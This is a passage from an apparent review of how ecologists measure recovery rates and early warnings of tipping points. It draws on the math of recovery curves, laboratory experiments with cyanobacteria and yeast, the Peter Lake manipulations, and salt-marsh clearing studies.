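After three weeks, 9% of the initial deviation remains, and the recovery rate calculated from the first and last weighings is 0.8 per week. But almost half of the remaining deviation is in the rare species, and that part needs about 46 more weeks to shrink tenfold, which is a rate of about 0.05 per week. An experimenter who stops at three weeks and takes 0.8 as the slowest recovery rate overestimates it by a factor of 16.

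The test would also fail to warn of worsening conditions. If they slowed the rare species' recovery to half its former rate, the gap after three weeks would be 9.4% instead of 9.0%, a difference too small to detect by weighing the meadow's plants.

Real communities may resemble this example. *A potential role for rare species in ecosystem dynamics* describes an earlier mathematical result for two species, in which a common species harms a rare one without being affected in return. The rare species then determines the long-term recovery rate. The paper also studies whether rare species play a similar role in communities of many species. If they often do, total biomass is a poor state variable, since rare species contribute little to it.

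One remedy is to wait. Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman (2015) explain in *Resilience, reactivity and variability* that after almost any shock, a system ends up returning along its slowest direction, so the late part of the record has the right slope whatever the shock was. By then, however, the deviation may be too small to distinguish from noise. It is better to shock the slow part directly. If the experimenter removes a tenth of the rare species only, and counts that species, the whole deviation decays slowly from the start. An experimenter who doesn't know which part is slow can shock different parts in turn and use the slowest recovery rate.

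### When the deviation grows first

In systems with several variables, a deviation may grow before it shrinks, even though the equilibrium is stable. Neubert and Caswell introduced the term "reactive" for such equilibria in 1997. Reactivity is the fastest rate at which any small deviation can grow immediately after the shock. *Reactivity and stability of large ecosystems* points out that this early growth carries a population further from equilibrium and so raises its risk of dying out by chance.

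Arnoldi and colleagues give an example with two species that benefit each other unequally. Let x₁ and x₂ be their deviations from equilibrium:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + 2.5\,x_2 \qquad\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = 0.1\,x_1 - x_2$$

The two recovery rates are 0.5 and 1.5, so every deviation eventually disappears. If a pulse removes one unit of each species, species 2 starts to recover immediately. Species 1 declines further at first because it depends heavily on species 2, and losing that support outweighs its own tendency to recover. Its deviation grows by 41% before it starts to shrink.

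The combined deviation (the square root of x₁² + x₂²) initially grows at a rate of 0.3 and peaks at about 9% above its starting value. After two time units it is still at 73% of that value, an average recovery rate of 0.16. The long-term rate is 0.5, so an experimenter who fitted a single exponential to these first two time units would think the system much less stable than it is.

Reactivity describes only the first instant after a pulse. *Resilience of Dynamical Systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) compares two systems with the same long-term recovery rate and the same reactivity. Its equations imply that the worst possible pulse grows by 38% at its peak in one system and by 7% in the other. The size of that peak, called the maximal amplification, is more useful than reactivity for judging how far a pulse could carry the system.

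Unlike the long-term recovery rate, reactivity depends on the units. If species 1 in the example above is counted in units five times as large, the two equations become symmetric, and the combined deviation shrinks from the start after any pulse. Species 1 still declines by 41% more than the pulse removed, but that decline now contributes less to the combined deviation. Anyone who claims that a system is reactive therefore needs to state how the variables are weighted.

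A plot of the logarithm of the gap shows both problems, the hidden slow part and the early growth. The experimenter should fit only the stretch where the curve has become straight. If the curve is still flattening at the end of the record, the slowest rate is probably lower than the rate estimated from the final slope.

### Other ways to score a recovery

Researchers also score recoveries without fitting a rate, and the scores can disagree. Krakovská and colleagues list ten indicators under engineering resilience alone.

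The most intuitive measure is the time until the system is back within some distance of normal, say 1%. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) calls this the convergence time. It doesn't assume a particular recovery curve, and it is often what a manager wants to know. However, it depends on how far the shock displaced the system as well as on the speed of return, as *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest* also stresses. If two forests have the same recovery rate, one that lost 40% of its trees takes 1.6 times as long to get within 1% of normal as one that lost 10%.

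Morr and colleagues allow for this by dividing the convergence time by the size of the shock, and they call the result the convergence pace. This overcorrects when the return is exponential. If the shock doubles from 10% to 20%, the time to return to within 1% increases by only 30%, so the pace makes recovery from the larger shock look better.

Hillebrand and Kunze had to compare microbes with trees, so they rescaled every experiment to the same duration and measured recovery as the slope of the disturbed plot's return towards the control. This slope is steeper for plots that fell further because they have more to recover. The study found that communities with low resistance (a large initial change) tended to return faster, but some of that pattern may come from this measure of recovery.

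Another option is to take the area under the deviation over the whole return and divide it by the deviation's initial size. If the deviation decays as a single exponential, the result is exactly the relaxation time, 1/λ. If it decays at several rates, the result is the sum of each component's share of the shock divided by its rate, so a small, slow component can add a lot to the total.

The table compares the two-species meadow with a second meadow that has a single recovery rate of 0.5 per week.

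| Measure | Two-species meadow | Single-rate meadow | Recovers better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks until 10% of the gap is left | 2.8 | 4.6 | Two-species |
| Weeks until 1% of the gap is left | 32 | 9.2 | Single-rate |
| Slowest recovery rate, per week | 0.05 | 0.5 | Single-rate |
| Area divided by initial gap, in weeks | 1.95 | 2.0 | About equal |

The ranking at a 10% cut-off is the reverse of the ranking at 1%. Rankings can disagree like this whenever the systems' returns have different shapes. If every system returned along a single exponential after the same relative shock, all the measures in the table would agree.

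The time to reach a loose cut-off may hardly depend on the slowest rate, so it can also fail to show that a tipping point is approaching. If the rare species in the meadow stopped recovering, the time until 10% of the gap remains would rise only from 2.8 to 2.9 weeks. The area would grow without limit, so it gives a good warning even when the experimenter can't separate the fast and slow parts of the recovery.

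But the area is very sensitive to the baseline. In the healthy tank, a 10-gram pulse produces an area of 20 gram-days. If the experimenter sets the normal level half a gram too high and sums the gap over 40 days, the error adds another 20 gram-days and doubles the apparent relaxation time.

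## Recovery experiments on laboratory populations

Microbes suit recovery tests because they go through many generations in a few weeks and an experimenter can deliberately let a population collapse. Veraart and colleagues repeatedly applied small disturbances to cyanobacteria as the population approached a tipping point. A group at MIT used yeast to locate both the population's stable size and the threshold below which it collapses, so they could check whether recovery slows as the basin of attraction shrinks.

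### Cyanobacteria under rising light

Cyanobacteria need light for photosynthesis, but very bright light damages them. The cells in a dense culture shade one another, so the culture can persist under light that would stop a thin culture from growing. If the light gets strong enough, this shade no longer protects the cells. Some die, the culture lets more light through, and more die. Models of this feedback have a fold at the light level where the dense culture can no longer sustain itself.

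Veraart and colleagues grew the cyanobacterium *Aphanizomenon flos-aquae* in two 1.7-litre chemostats, which are vessels with a constant inflow of fresh medium and an equal outflow of culture. Each day they raised the light by 23 micromoles of photons per square metre per second in one vessel and by 29 in the other. They began the perturbation pulses once the density of the cultures was stable, when the light had reached 477 and 571 micromoles respectively. Each culture received six pulses, four to five days apart, and then collapsed.

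For each pulse, the experimenters flushed the vessel with 170 millilitres of sterile medium, a tenth of the vessel's volume. The paper first stated that this removed 10% of the biomass. A correction three months later put the loss at 3–5%, because the medium had mixed incompletely with the culture. The error hardly matters for the recovery rates, since in an exponential return λ does not depend on the size of the initial gap.

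Sensors on the outer wall recorded how much light passed through the culture, and the experimenters used the dimming per metre as their measure of biomass. This gave them a reading every five minutes without disturbing the cells. Neither culture was kept at constant light as a control, so they had to construct a baseline. For each pulse, they drew a quadratic curve from the period just before it to the period just before the next one, and measured how far biomass fell below this curve.

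The recovery rate was the slope of the logarithm of the gap over the first 18–20 hours. The window was short because the sensors came off every day while someone scraped the vessel walls, and went back on in slightly different positions. Each pulse came two hours after the daily increase in light, so the light stayed constant within the window.

Veraart and colleagues found that recovery slowed in both cultures. The recovery rate began to fall far from the collapse and tended to fall more steeply closer to it, as the square-root law for a fold predicts, while biomass stayed relatively high until the end. The combined trend was significant (P = 0.001) and remained so without the last pulse in each culture (P = 0.015), so it did not depend only on measurements taken just before the collapse.

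The individual rates are less certain than the trend. At a recovery rate of 1 per day, near the upper end of the measured range, more than half of the gap closes within the 18–20 hours. At 0.2 per day, only about 15% closes, so the estimate depends heavily on the baseline. At that rate, 37–45% of the gap would also remain when the next pulse arrived, although the baseline is set as if recovery were complete by then. This inflates slow rates, as the overlapping pulses did in the stressed tank, so the true decline may have been steeper than the measured one.

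A more basic weakness is that the light increased over time, so recovery might have slowed because the cultures were deteriorating with age. The experimenters separately measured light stress, using the efficiency with which the cells' photosynthetic machinery used light. This efficiency fell linearly as the light increased and approached zero at the collapse. Light is therefore the most plausible cause, though a third culture kept at constant light would have settled the question more directly.

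The sensors also recorded small fluctuations between the pulses. Their autocorrelation varied a lot from day to day but rose significantly towards the collapse (P = 0.007), while their variance showed no clear trend (P = 0.10). The experiment was not designed to test these passive indicators, and some of the fluctuations came from the sensors and lamps.

Veraart and colleagues suggest that slowing down could be used to rank complex systems from stable to critical, but not to predict when a transition will happen. Their data support ranking states of one system, but not comparing different systems, such as a lake and a forest.

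### Yeast with a measured ridge

In the cyanobacteria experiment, recovery slowed before a collapse, but the researchers did not measure how large a loss the cultures could have survived. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues measured this limit directly in budding yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012).

Yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell also feeds on sugars released by its neighbours. When cells are scarce, they get little of this shared sugar. Growth per cell was about 40% higher at intermediate densities than at low ones, and competition for food slowed it again at high densities. A population has a strong Allee effect if it declines when its density is below a critical level because its members are too few to help one another.

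Every day the experimenters moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 750, they transferred one part in 750, so the population had to multiply 750-fold by the next day, or double about 9.6 times, to hold steady. The dilution factor, which acts like a death rate, was the control parameter.

To find the threshold density below which populations tend to collapse, researchers started many cultures at very different densities and followed them for six days. Large populations settled at a stable density and small ones died out. The researchers divided each day's density by the previous day's and plotted this ratio against the previous day's density. The ratio is 1 where a population replaces itself, which happens at both the stable density and the threshold. Near the threshold, some replicates survived and others went extinct by chance.

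They repeated this at eight dilution factors. At 250, the populations always reached a stable density. Between 500 and 1,600, they could survive or die out, depending on their starting density. As the dilution factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density increased, until the two met and every population collapsed. A later reanalysis of the data, *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, puts the tipping point at 1,600.

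Most studies can't map a basin this way. A population doesn't stay on the basin's boundary, so watching an undisturbed system never reveals where the boundary is. Researchers have to start copies of the system on both sides of it, at each value of the control parameter, and let some of them die out. Nobody can do this with a single lake or fishery.

Dai and colleagues then checked that a smaller basin made the populations more vulnerable. They let cultures settle for four days at dilution factors between 250 and 825, then added 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Populations at the lower dilution factors recovered, but those at the higher ones fell below the critical density because of the salt and went extinct. The highest dilution factor tested was only about half the value at the tipping point.

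The salt shock tested ecological resilience but was far too strong for a recovery test. To see whether recovery also slowed, Dai and colleagues followed at least 46 undisturbed replicates in each condition for five days. The autocorrelation time, which is the typical time fluctuations persist, rose from less than two days to more than a week at dilution factors above 1,200. This means that the share of a deviation left after one day rose from less than 61% to more than 87%. A separate estimate, from fitting an exponential return to the stable density, also showed slower recovery.

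The fluctuations also grew. Their standard deviation more than doubled, and their size relative to the average density more than quadrupled. Both measures began to rise substantially at a dilution factor of around 1,000, well short of the tipping point. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, showed no systematic change, although theorists had earlier proposed it as a warning signal.

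Before the yeast study, Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, had looked for passive warning signals in laboratory populations of water fleas as conditions worsened. Dai and colleagues argue that those populations probably declined through a transcritical bifurcation, without a sudden collapse. They also argue that neither the water flea study nor the cyanobacteria study had located its tipping point by experiment. The yeast study did, so it could show that the warning came before a known fold.

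### Recovery over distance

Real populations are rarely isolated in separate containers, and immigration from healthy neighbours shortens a damaged patch's return time.

Dai, Korolev and Gore (2013), in *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations*, measured recovery by distance. A patch kept in poor condition lowers the density of neighbouring patches, because they send it more individuals than they get back. The recovery length is the distance from the poor patch over which density returns to normal. In connected yeast populations, it increased substantially before collapse. The passive indicators also rose, but less than in isolated populations, possibly because movement between patches evened out local fluctuations.

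A simple model shows how recovery length relates to recovery rate. Suppose individuals spread at random with diffusion coefficient D, and a small gap u in density closes at rate λ where nothing flows in. Next to a permanently bad patch, the gap at distance z settles where spreading and recovery balance:

$$D\,\frac{d^2u}{dz^2} = \lambda u \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad u(z) = u(0)\,e^{-z/L}, \qquad L = \sqrt{D/\lambda}$$

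When the recovery rate λ falls to a quarter, the recovery length L doubles and the relaxation time quadruples. L therefore responds less strongly, but an observer can measure it from a single map of densities, without waiting for a recovery. L also depends on how far individuals move, so a longer recovery length shows that λ has fallen only if dispersal has stayed about the same.

### Yeast with freeloaders

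The yeast in these experiments all cooperated by producing the enzyme that breaks down sucrose. Other strains don't produce it and live off the sugar that cooperators release. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, found that these strains can invade a cooperative population and reach a viable equilibrium with it, but that the mixed population is less resilient. When the experimenters suddenly made the dilution much harsher, all the purely cooperative populations survived but only one of six mixed populations did, according to Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*. Observing the environment before the shock would not have revealed this difference, which came from the make-up of the population.

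Freeloaders also make recovery harder to measure. When producers are common, freeloaders multiply and use up the benefits producers provide. Both types then suffer, and the balance shifts back towards producers. After a disturbance, the two populations oscillate around their equilibrium, so the number of producers alone can rise or fall while the community as a whole is still far from recovered.

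Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics of a producer-freeloader ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, followed these oscillations for over 100 generations in several environments. The number of producers increased as the environment deteriorated, so counting only producers would have suggested that the community was getting healthier. But the joint dynamics of the two populations slowed as the tipping point approached. Chen and colleagues conclude that advance warning in complex communities may require analysing the interacting populations together.

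For a pulse test, this means counting both types after each shock and fitting a single model in which each type's future numbers depend on the current numbers of both. An exponential fitted to the producers alone could give almost any recovery rate, depending on which part of the oscillation the samples covered.

### Different stresses, different warnings

The first yeast study changed only the dilution factor. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, asked whether those signals would work as well if something else caused the collapse.

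The dilution factor rose by 10% per day from 500 in one group of cultures, and the sucrose concentration fell by 20% per day in another. Both groups collapsed within a few weeks. The relative size of the fluctuations rose before both collapses, but more clearly under dilution, where it was already well above normal at least three days before the estimated tipping point, when the dilution factor was about 25% below its critical value. Autocorrelation time showed no significant trend under either stress. Neither indicator rose in a comparison group kept at a dilution factor of 500, so the ageing of the cultures can't explain the larger fluctuations.

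The difference between the two stresses could have come from the speed at which they worsened. To rule this out, the experimenters repeated the comparison with conditions held constant at many levels. For each level they calculated the recovery rate from the way one day's density determined the next, and the basin size as the distance between the stable and critical densities. (These recovery rates come from the measured growth of many cultures and not from pulses applied to one of them.)

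Basin size and recovery rate both fell under either stress, but for the same loss of basin size, the recovery rate fell further under dilution than under sucrose shortage. An experimenter who had calibrated a recovery test under dilution would therefore overestimate the remaining basin if the actual stress was sucrose shortage, because the population would still recover fairly quickly after its basin had shrunk. A third stress, constant salt, gave results between the other two.

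Recovery rate and basin size can even move in opposite directions. In simulations fitted to the yeast, Dai and colleagues reduced both the carrying capacity and the dilution. Under some combinations, the population recovered faster and faster as its basin shrank. They compare this to a wild population whose habitat is breaking up while people hunt it less. Their measurements were consistent with this, since in some pairs of conditions the population recovered faster in the one with the smaller basin. None of the three stresses moved the two quantities in opposite directions when applied alone.

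Dai and colleagues measured the basin by how many individuals the population could lose, but they note that the ratio of the stable density to the critical density is more suitable when disturbances remove a fixed fraction of the population. If the stable density is 100 and the critical density is 20, the population can lose 80 individuals, or 80% of its members. If both densities halve, it can lose only 40 individuals but still 80%, so it has become less resilient to disturbances that remove a fixed number of individuals but not to those that remove a fixed fraction.

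### Organisms that adapt during the test

Faassen, Veraart and colleagues (2015) found in *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* that light-stressed cyanobacteria change as conditions worsen, whereas all the extrapolations so far assume that the organisms stay the same.

The experiment tested for hysteresis, in which a system recovers along a different path from the one by which it declined. If a system has two stable states, conditions must improve beyond the level at which it collapsed before the old state returns. The cyanobacteria did show this delayed recovery, which is direct evidence of a second stable state.

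The cells adapted physiologically to the bright light, and the population departed from the path the model predicted and avoided extinction. Faassen and colleagues add that slow changes can hide which state such a system is in.

If a population adapts between tests, the estimated tipping point can be too high. Suppose a culture's fold is at 1,000 units of light, and an experimenter measures its recovery rate, λ, at 600 and then at 800 units. Between the tests the cells adapt, and the fold moves to 1,100. Near a fold, λ² is proportional to the remaining distance, which was 400 units at the first test and 300 at the second. A straight line through the two values of λ², plotted against light, reaches zero at 1,400 units. If the cells keep adapting at the same pace, they will last until 1,400. If they have already adapted as far as they can, they will collapse at 1,100, which is 300 units below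 the estimate.

To check for adaptation, an experimenter can return the culture to an earlier light level and repeat the pulse. If it recovers at a different rate than before, the organisms or something else in the vessel has changed. The check takes extra time, during which the cells may adapt again, and it works only while the population is still in its original basin of attraction.

### Advantages the field lacks

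In the yeast experiments, the researchers had already found the tipping point by killing enough populations, so they could tell how early each warning came. Lake managers, by contrast, usually learn where a threshold is only by crossing it. Knowing the tipping point also makes it possible to check a forecast's accuracy. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* builds on the same yeast system to test whether recovery rates can predict stability under future conditions.

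Replicates made small changes detectable, because averaging over 46 independent cultures cuts the random error to about a seventh of that of a single culture. The cyanobacteria experiment had only two cultures, and it succeeded partly because the conditions were so constant. The temperature stayed at 21 °C, the medium stayed the same, and the only intended changes were the pulses and the daily increase in light. Outdoors, a warm week or a storm during a recovery can change both the population's normal level and the speed of the recovery.

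Another advantage was that yeast reproduces quickly, with nearly 48 doublings in five days at a dilution factor of 750. A plant that reproduces once a year would need about half a century for 48 generations, and few places would keep the same climate and management for that long. Veraart and colleagues expect deliberate probing to be feasible mainly in smaller systems with suitable timescales, where natural fluctuations are small compared with the pulse.

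The researchers also chose organisms with a known positive feedback, so they expected a fold from the start. Their results are good evidence that recovery slows before this kind of collapse, but can't show how often slower recovery in an unfamiliar system would be a false alarm, because none of the experiments started with a mix of systems with and without tipping points.

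## Experiments on whole lakes and in salt marshes

In the best-known field experiments on tipping points, researchers changed the conditions in a whole lake and monitored its natural fluctuations. They applied a sustained change (a press) rather than a brief one (a pulse), and did not time the lake's recovery. The results are still relevant to recovery tests because both methods rely on critical slowing down. Recovery is easier to time directly in salt marshes, because the plants stay in place and a researcher can watch a bare patch fill in.

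*Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) describes two kinds of whole-lake experiment, one that added predatory fish and one that added nutrients. Both used Peter Lake, a small lake in Michigan, and left neighbouring Paul Lake unaltered for comparison.

### Adding bass to Peter Lake

At the start of the first experiment, small fish dominated Peter Lake. They ate zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. Largemouth bass eat small fish, so enough bass should let larger zooplankton return and change how the whole food web works. Paul Lake, on the other side of an earthen dike, already had 200 to 330 adult bass.

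In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues added bass to Peter Lake, which started with about 39 adults. They added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 in July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,300 young bass. Small fish declined as the young bass grew, and by mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and algae.

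The researchers measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, by hand every day and with floating sensors every five minutes. For each day they calculated several indicators from the previous 28 daily readings. Variance in Peter Lake was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. The return rate was close to zero in July 2009 and again in 2010 until late July. Fluctuations also shifted from fast to slow. The first near-zero return rates came about 13 months before the food webs matched.

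Carpenter and colleagues estimated this return rate by fitting a straight line that predicts each day's chlorophyll from the previous day's, not by timing a recovery. If the slope of that line is b, a fraction b of any deviation should remain after one day, and the return rate is 1 − b. A slope of 0.6 gives a return rate of 0.4, or a recovery rate λ of 0.51 per day if the return is exponential. The slope nearly equals the autocorrelation, so the return rate and the autocorrelation cannot count as independent evidence.

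With only 28 readings, the estimate is also imprecise. If the true slope is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15, so a single window could easily give a return rate between 0.25 and 0.55. Carpenter and colleagues found that windows shorter than about 20 days were too noisy to use.

Cycles are a more serious problem. The researchers expected algae and zooplankton to rise and fall in turn during the change, and chlorophyll did swing strongly in 2009 and early 2010. A steady 20-day cycle gives an autocorrelation of 0.95, and so a return rate of 0.05, no matter how quickly the lake would recover from a separate shock. Some of the apparent slowing may therefore have come from these swings. A pulse test could have helped, since the experimenter would know when the shock happened and could fit a curve that includes an oscillation.

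Weather is an unlikely explanation for the warnings, because Peter Lake and Paul Lake had the same weather and only Peter Lake showed them. Peter Lake also wasn't naturally more variable, since its chlorophyll had varied less relative to its average than Paul Lake's in each of the three years before the experiment. A statistical test found nonlinear behaviour in Peter Lake (P = 0.011) but not in Paul Lake (P = 0.18), as expected if only Peter Lake was going through a regime shift.

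However, the warnings appeared while the food web was already changing. Carpenter and colleagues measure the lead time up to the completion of the shift, and they acknowledge not knowing the precise mechanism. Nobody had located a tipping point in bass numbers, so the experiment can't show how far from it the warnings began. The rising variance and autocorrelation are consistent with critical slowing down, as *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* states, but other processes could also produce them.

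The choice of chlorophyll was not essential. Pace, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Zooplankton provide early warning of a regime shift*, looked for the signals one level up the food chain, in a version of the experiment that ran for four years. Either way, the method needs a lot of data. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says that it takes intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. (Most lakes also lack an untouched neighbour, and O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, reached the more pessimistic conclusion in their title.)

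### Stopping the nutrients in time

*Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), a study led by Pace, tested whether anyone could act on a warning, which the bass experiment had not done. The researchers gradually added nitrogen and phosphorus to Peter Lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria. Paul Lake again received nothing, while a third lake, Tuesday Lake, received nutrients throughout.

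Each day, the researchers used a statistical test to compare the variance and autocorrelation in Peter Lake with those in Paul Lake, and added the new difference to a running total. They stopped adding nutrients when the total crossed a limit they had set before the experiment. By then, phosphorus in Peter Lake had risen substantially. It peaked at 39 micrograms per litre, at least five times the average in any summer of the bass experiment.

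Pace, quoted by the University of Virginia (2017), said the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom. After the additions stopped, algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH fell quickly to levels similar to those in Paul Lake. Tuesday Lake, where the additions continued, had a large bloom.

Peter Lake's quick reversal is good evidence that the warnings came early enough to be useful, but weaker evidence that the lake was close to a tipping point. A lake with only one stable state would also clear once the nutrients stopped, whereas a lake that had tipped into a second stable state would stay green for a while even with fewer nutrients. So either the researchers stopped before the tipping point or there wasn't one. Repeating the experiment and stopping the nutrients later each time could have shown which was true, at some risk to the lake.

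Tuesday Lake was also an imperfect comparison, because its water is stained brown and Peter Lake's is fairly clear. But Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson (2019), in *Long-term studies and reproducibility*, report that adding nutrients to Peter Lake in nine different years gave reproducible results. This makes it less likely that a bloom there arose by chance. It also suggests that the blooms did not put the lake into a lasting green state, since researchers could repeat the experiment.

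Spatial patterns in a lake can also warn of a bloom. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that variation between places and the similarity of neighbouring places changed before a bloom in an enriched lake, but not in an unenriched one. They had reason to doubt this would work, because moving water can erase the patterns that living things create.

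Conditions are hard to control even in an experimental lake. In 2024, researchers dyed Peter Lake blue to deprive the algae of light and then added fertilizer. The lake bloomed anyway, and a news item from the University of Wisconsin–Madison says the team suspected that repeated rain had flushed out the dye. Any recovery timed that summer would have been measured under changing light.

### Pulses of nutrients

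Adding nutrients once, instead of every day, looks like an easy way to turn these experiments into recovery tests. Ecologists have applied such pulses, but usually to compare different communities rather than one community at different distances from a threshold. For example, Cottingham and Schindler (2000), in *Effects of grazer community structure on phytoplankton response to nutrient pulses*, studied how the types of grazers present affect the algae's response.

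*Response of Natural Cyanobacteria and Algae Assemblages to a Nutrient Pulse* compares water samples from sites with different nutrient levels. A nutrient pulse increased algal growth most in water that was already rich in nutrients. The response may have been weaker in nutrient-poor water because microbes took up the added nutrients or because more zooplankton ate the extra algae.

The study describes the poorer waters as more resilient, but a weak initial response shows resistance, and the study doesn't report how quickly the waters recovered. The researchers classified the waters by chlorophyll content, which doesn't show how close they were to a tipping point. A nutrient-rich lake that has been green for decades, for example, could be very stable.

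According to a grant abstract from the early 2000s, listed in the database Grantome, ecologists had run relatively few experimental tests of the theory of recovery, and most studies dealt with disturbances that remove living material, such as hurricanes and floods. It was unclear whether the theory also held for additions such as nutrient pulses.

One reason to expect a difference is that added nutrients linger after the pulse, as they did in Holling's lakes after the sewage stopped. Suppose the extra nutrients disappear at a rate μ and the algae, left to themselves, recover at a rate λ. If the algae respond to the extra nutrients in proportion, the surplus of algae after t days is

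$$a(t) \propto e^{-\mu t} - e^{-\lambda t}$$

With μ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5 per day, the surplus peaks around day 5 and then shrinks by about 5% per day. If the lake becomes less stable and λ falls to 0.25, the peak moves to day 8, but the later decline is still about 5% per day because the algae are only declining as fast as the nutrients. An experimenter who waited until the logarithm of the surplus fell in a straight line and then measured its slope would get 0.05 both times and miss the loss of stability.

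The timing of the peak does contain the information, provided that someone also measures the nutrients and fits both curves together. An experimenter could instead disturb the algae and leave the nutrients alone. This is hardly possible in a whole lake, but in an enclosure (a large bag or tube of lake water) the experimenter could filter out a tenth of the algae and return the water. With several enclosures, the experimenter could also apply different nutrient loads and let some enclosures bloom to locate the threshold.

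### Clearing and regrowth in salt marshes

Salt marshes have a feedback that could produce a tipping point. The plants slow currents and waves, so sand and clay settle among them and the ground rises. On higher ground, seawater covers the plants less often, so they grow better and trap more sediment. If the sea rises too quickly for the ground to keep up, a storm can turn the marsh into a bare mudflat, which plants struggle to recolonize.

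A team led by Jim van Belzen of NIOZ, the Royal Netherlands Institute for Sea Research, studied how marsh vegetation recovers from small disturbances. According to NIOZ's *Slower recovery forewarns tipping points in salt marsh ecosystems* (2017), the team saw recovery slow in both series of aerial photographs and field experiments at marshes in the Netherlands and the United States. NIOZ calls this the first direct observation of such slowing in a real ecosystem.

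The study is closer to a recovery test than the lake experiments are, because the researchers observed recovery instead of inferring it from fluctuations. The photographs and the field experiments gave the same result, in marshes on two continents, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. Photographs cover long periods, but nobody chose the size or timing of the disturbances in them. In an experiment, researchers can choose both, but they can follow the recovery only for as long as the project lasts.

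NIOZ goes too far in saying that slower recovery means a tipping point is imminent. Seawater also slows the growth of marsh plants directly, so plants on low ground would take longer to fill a gap even without the sediment feedback. If extra flooding merely halved the speed of every process in the marsh, recovery would take twice as long, but the marsh could withstand as large a shock as before.

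Two further observations would strengthen the case for a tipping point. The first is a bare patch that stays bare at a height where established marsh survives, which would indicate two stable states. The second is the height at which marsh gives way to mud. Researchers could then use recovery rates from several heights above that point to check whether the rate, or its square, falls in a straight line towards zero there. This method uses places higher up the shore to represent the same place at earlier dates, so it works only if the soil, species and waves are similar enough.

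### When a local shock reveals the state of the whole landscape

Unlike the pulses described so far, clearing a patch of marsh removes all the biomass in one place but barely changes the total across the landscape. The algae experiment, by contrast, removed a tenth of the biomass throughout the tank. Van de Leemput and colleagues used a model to test whether the regrowth of a cleared patch still indicates how close the whole landscape is to collapse.

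The researchers took the grazing model from earlier, with its fold at c ≈ 2.604, and let the vegetation spread through space. In one version, it spread by diffusion across a continuous landscape of 100 by 100 metres. In the other, it spread through a network of 100 separate patches, where any two patches had a 4% chance of being connected. They cleared either 1% or 5% of the landscape and waited until the centre of the cleared area was within 0.1 grams per square metre of its original biomass. They defined the recovery rate as 1 divided by the time this took, because the regrowth was often far from exponential.

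The recovery rate generally fell smoothly as grazing increased, so the local test detected the loss of resilience. But it worked for a different reason than a weak shock to the whole system would. A cleared area has crossed the threshold between the two states and would never return to its former state in isolation. It recovers only because vegetation spreads in from the surroundings. Heavy grazing weakens that surrounding vegetation, so the cleared area recovers more slowly. Van de Leemput and colleagues stress that this is therefore not critical slowing down in the strict sense.

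In the continuous landscape, a clearing either closes or spreads. If it is very large, vegetation advances into it when grazing is below the Maxwell point, and the bare ground spreads when grazing is above it. The Maxwell point is the level of grazing at which a straight border between the vegetated and overgrazed states does not move. In this model it lies at c ≈ 2.35, well before the fold.

Small clearings can still close beyond the Maxwell point, because vegetation surrounds them on all sides. For a round clearing that is wide compared with its border, the radius R changes at roughly

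$$\frac{dR}{dt} = s - \frac{D}{R}$$

Here D is the diffusion coefficient, and s is the speed at which a straight border would advance into the vegetation. The clearing closes if its radius R is smaller than D/s and spreads if R is larger. With D = 2.5 square metres per day and an invented border speed of 0.25 metres per day, the limit is 10 metres. An experimental clearing 5 metres in radius would therefore close, but one 15 metres in radius, made by a fire, would spread across the whole landscape.

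The speed of dispersal matters as much as the size of the clearing. Measuring distance in units of √D, where D is the diffusion coefficient, removes D from the model. A fivefold increase in D therefore has the same effect as dividing the clearing's width by √5, or about 2.2. Van de Leemput and colleagues compared diffusion coefficients of 2.5 and 12.5, and clearings 10 and 22.4 metres wide. The wide clearing with fast dispersal should behave almost exactly like the narrow one with slow dispersal, and in their simulations both could trigger a collapse before the fold.

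Comparing recovery rates between two landscapes can be misleading. If the plants in one marsh spread slowly by their roots and those in another spread quickly by seed, the first marsh will refill a clearing of the same size more slowly, even if both marshes are equally far from collapse. Repeating the test in one marsh, with clearings of the same size, avoids this problem as long as dispersal hasn't changed.

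In the network of patches, a third possible outcome is that a cleared patch stays overgrazed indefinitely without affecting the rest. Too little biomass arrives from its neighbours to lift it over the ridge, but they are in no danger of becoming overgrazed themselves. The table shows values calculated from the model's equations for the slower of the two dispersal rates between patches, 0.02 per day, assuming the neighbours stay at full biomass.

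| Grazing rate c | Recovery rate after a weak shock everywhere | Cleared patch with four neighbours | Cleared patch with two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.47 | Recovers | Recovers |
| 2.3 | 0.33 | Recovers | Stays overgrazed |
| 2.5 | 0.19 | Stays overgrazed | Stays overgrazed |

At c = 2.3, two researchers in the same landscape could reach opposite conclusions because one happened to choose a poorly connected patch. At the faster dispersal rate, 0.1 per day, every patch in the table would recover, including those at c = 2.5. A patch's failure to recover may therefore indicate poor connections more than an approaching collapse of the whole landscape.

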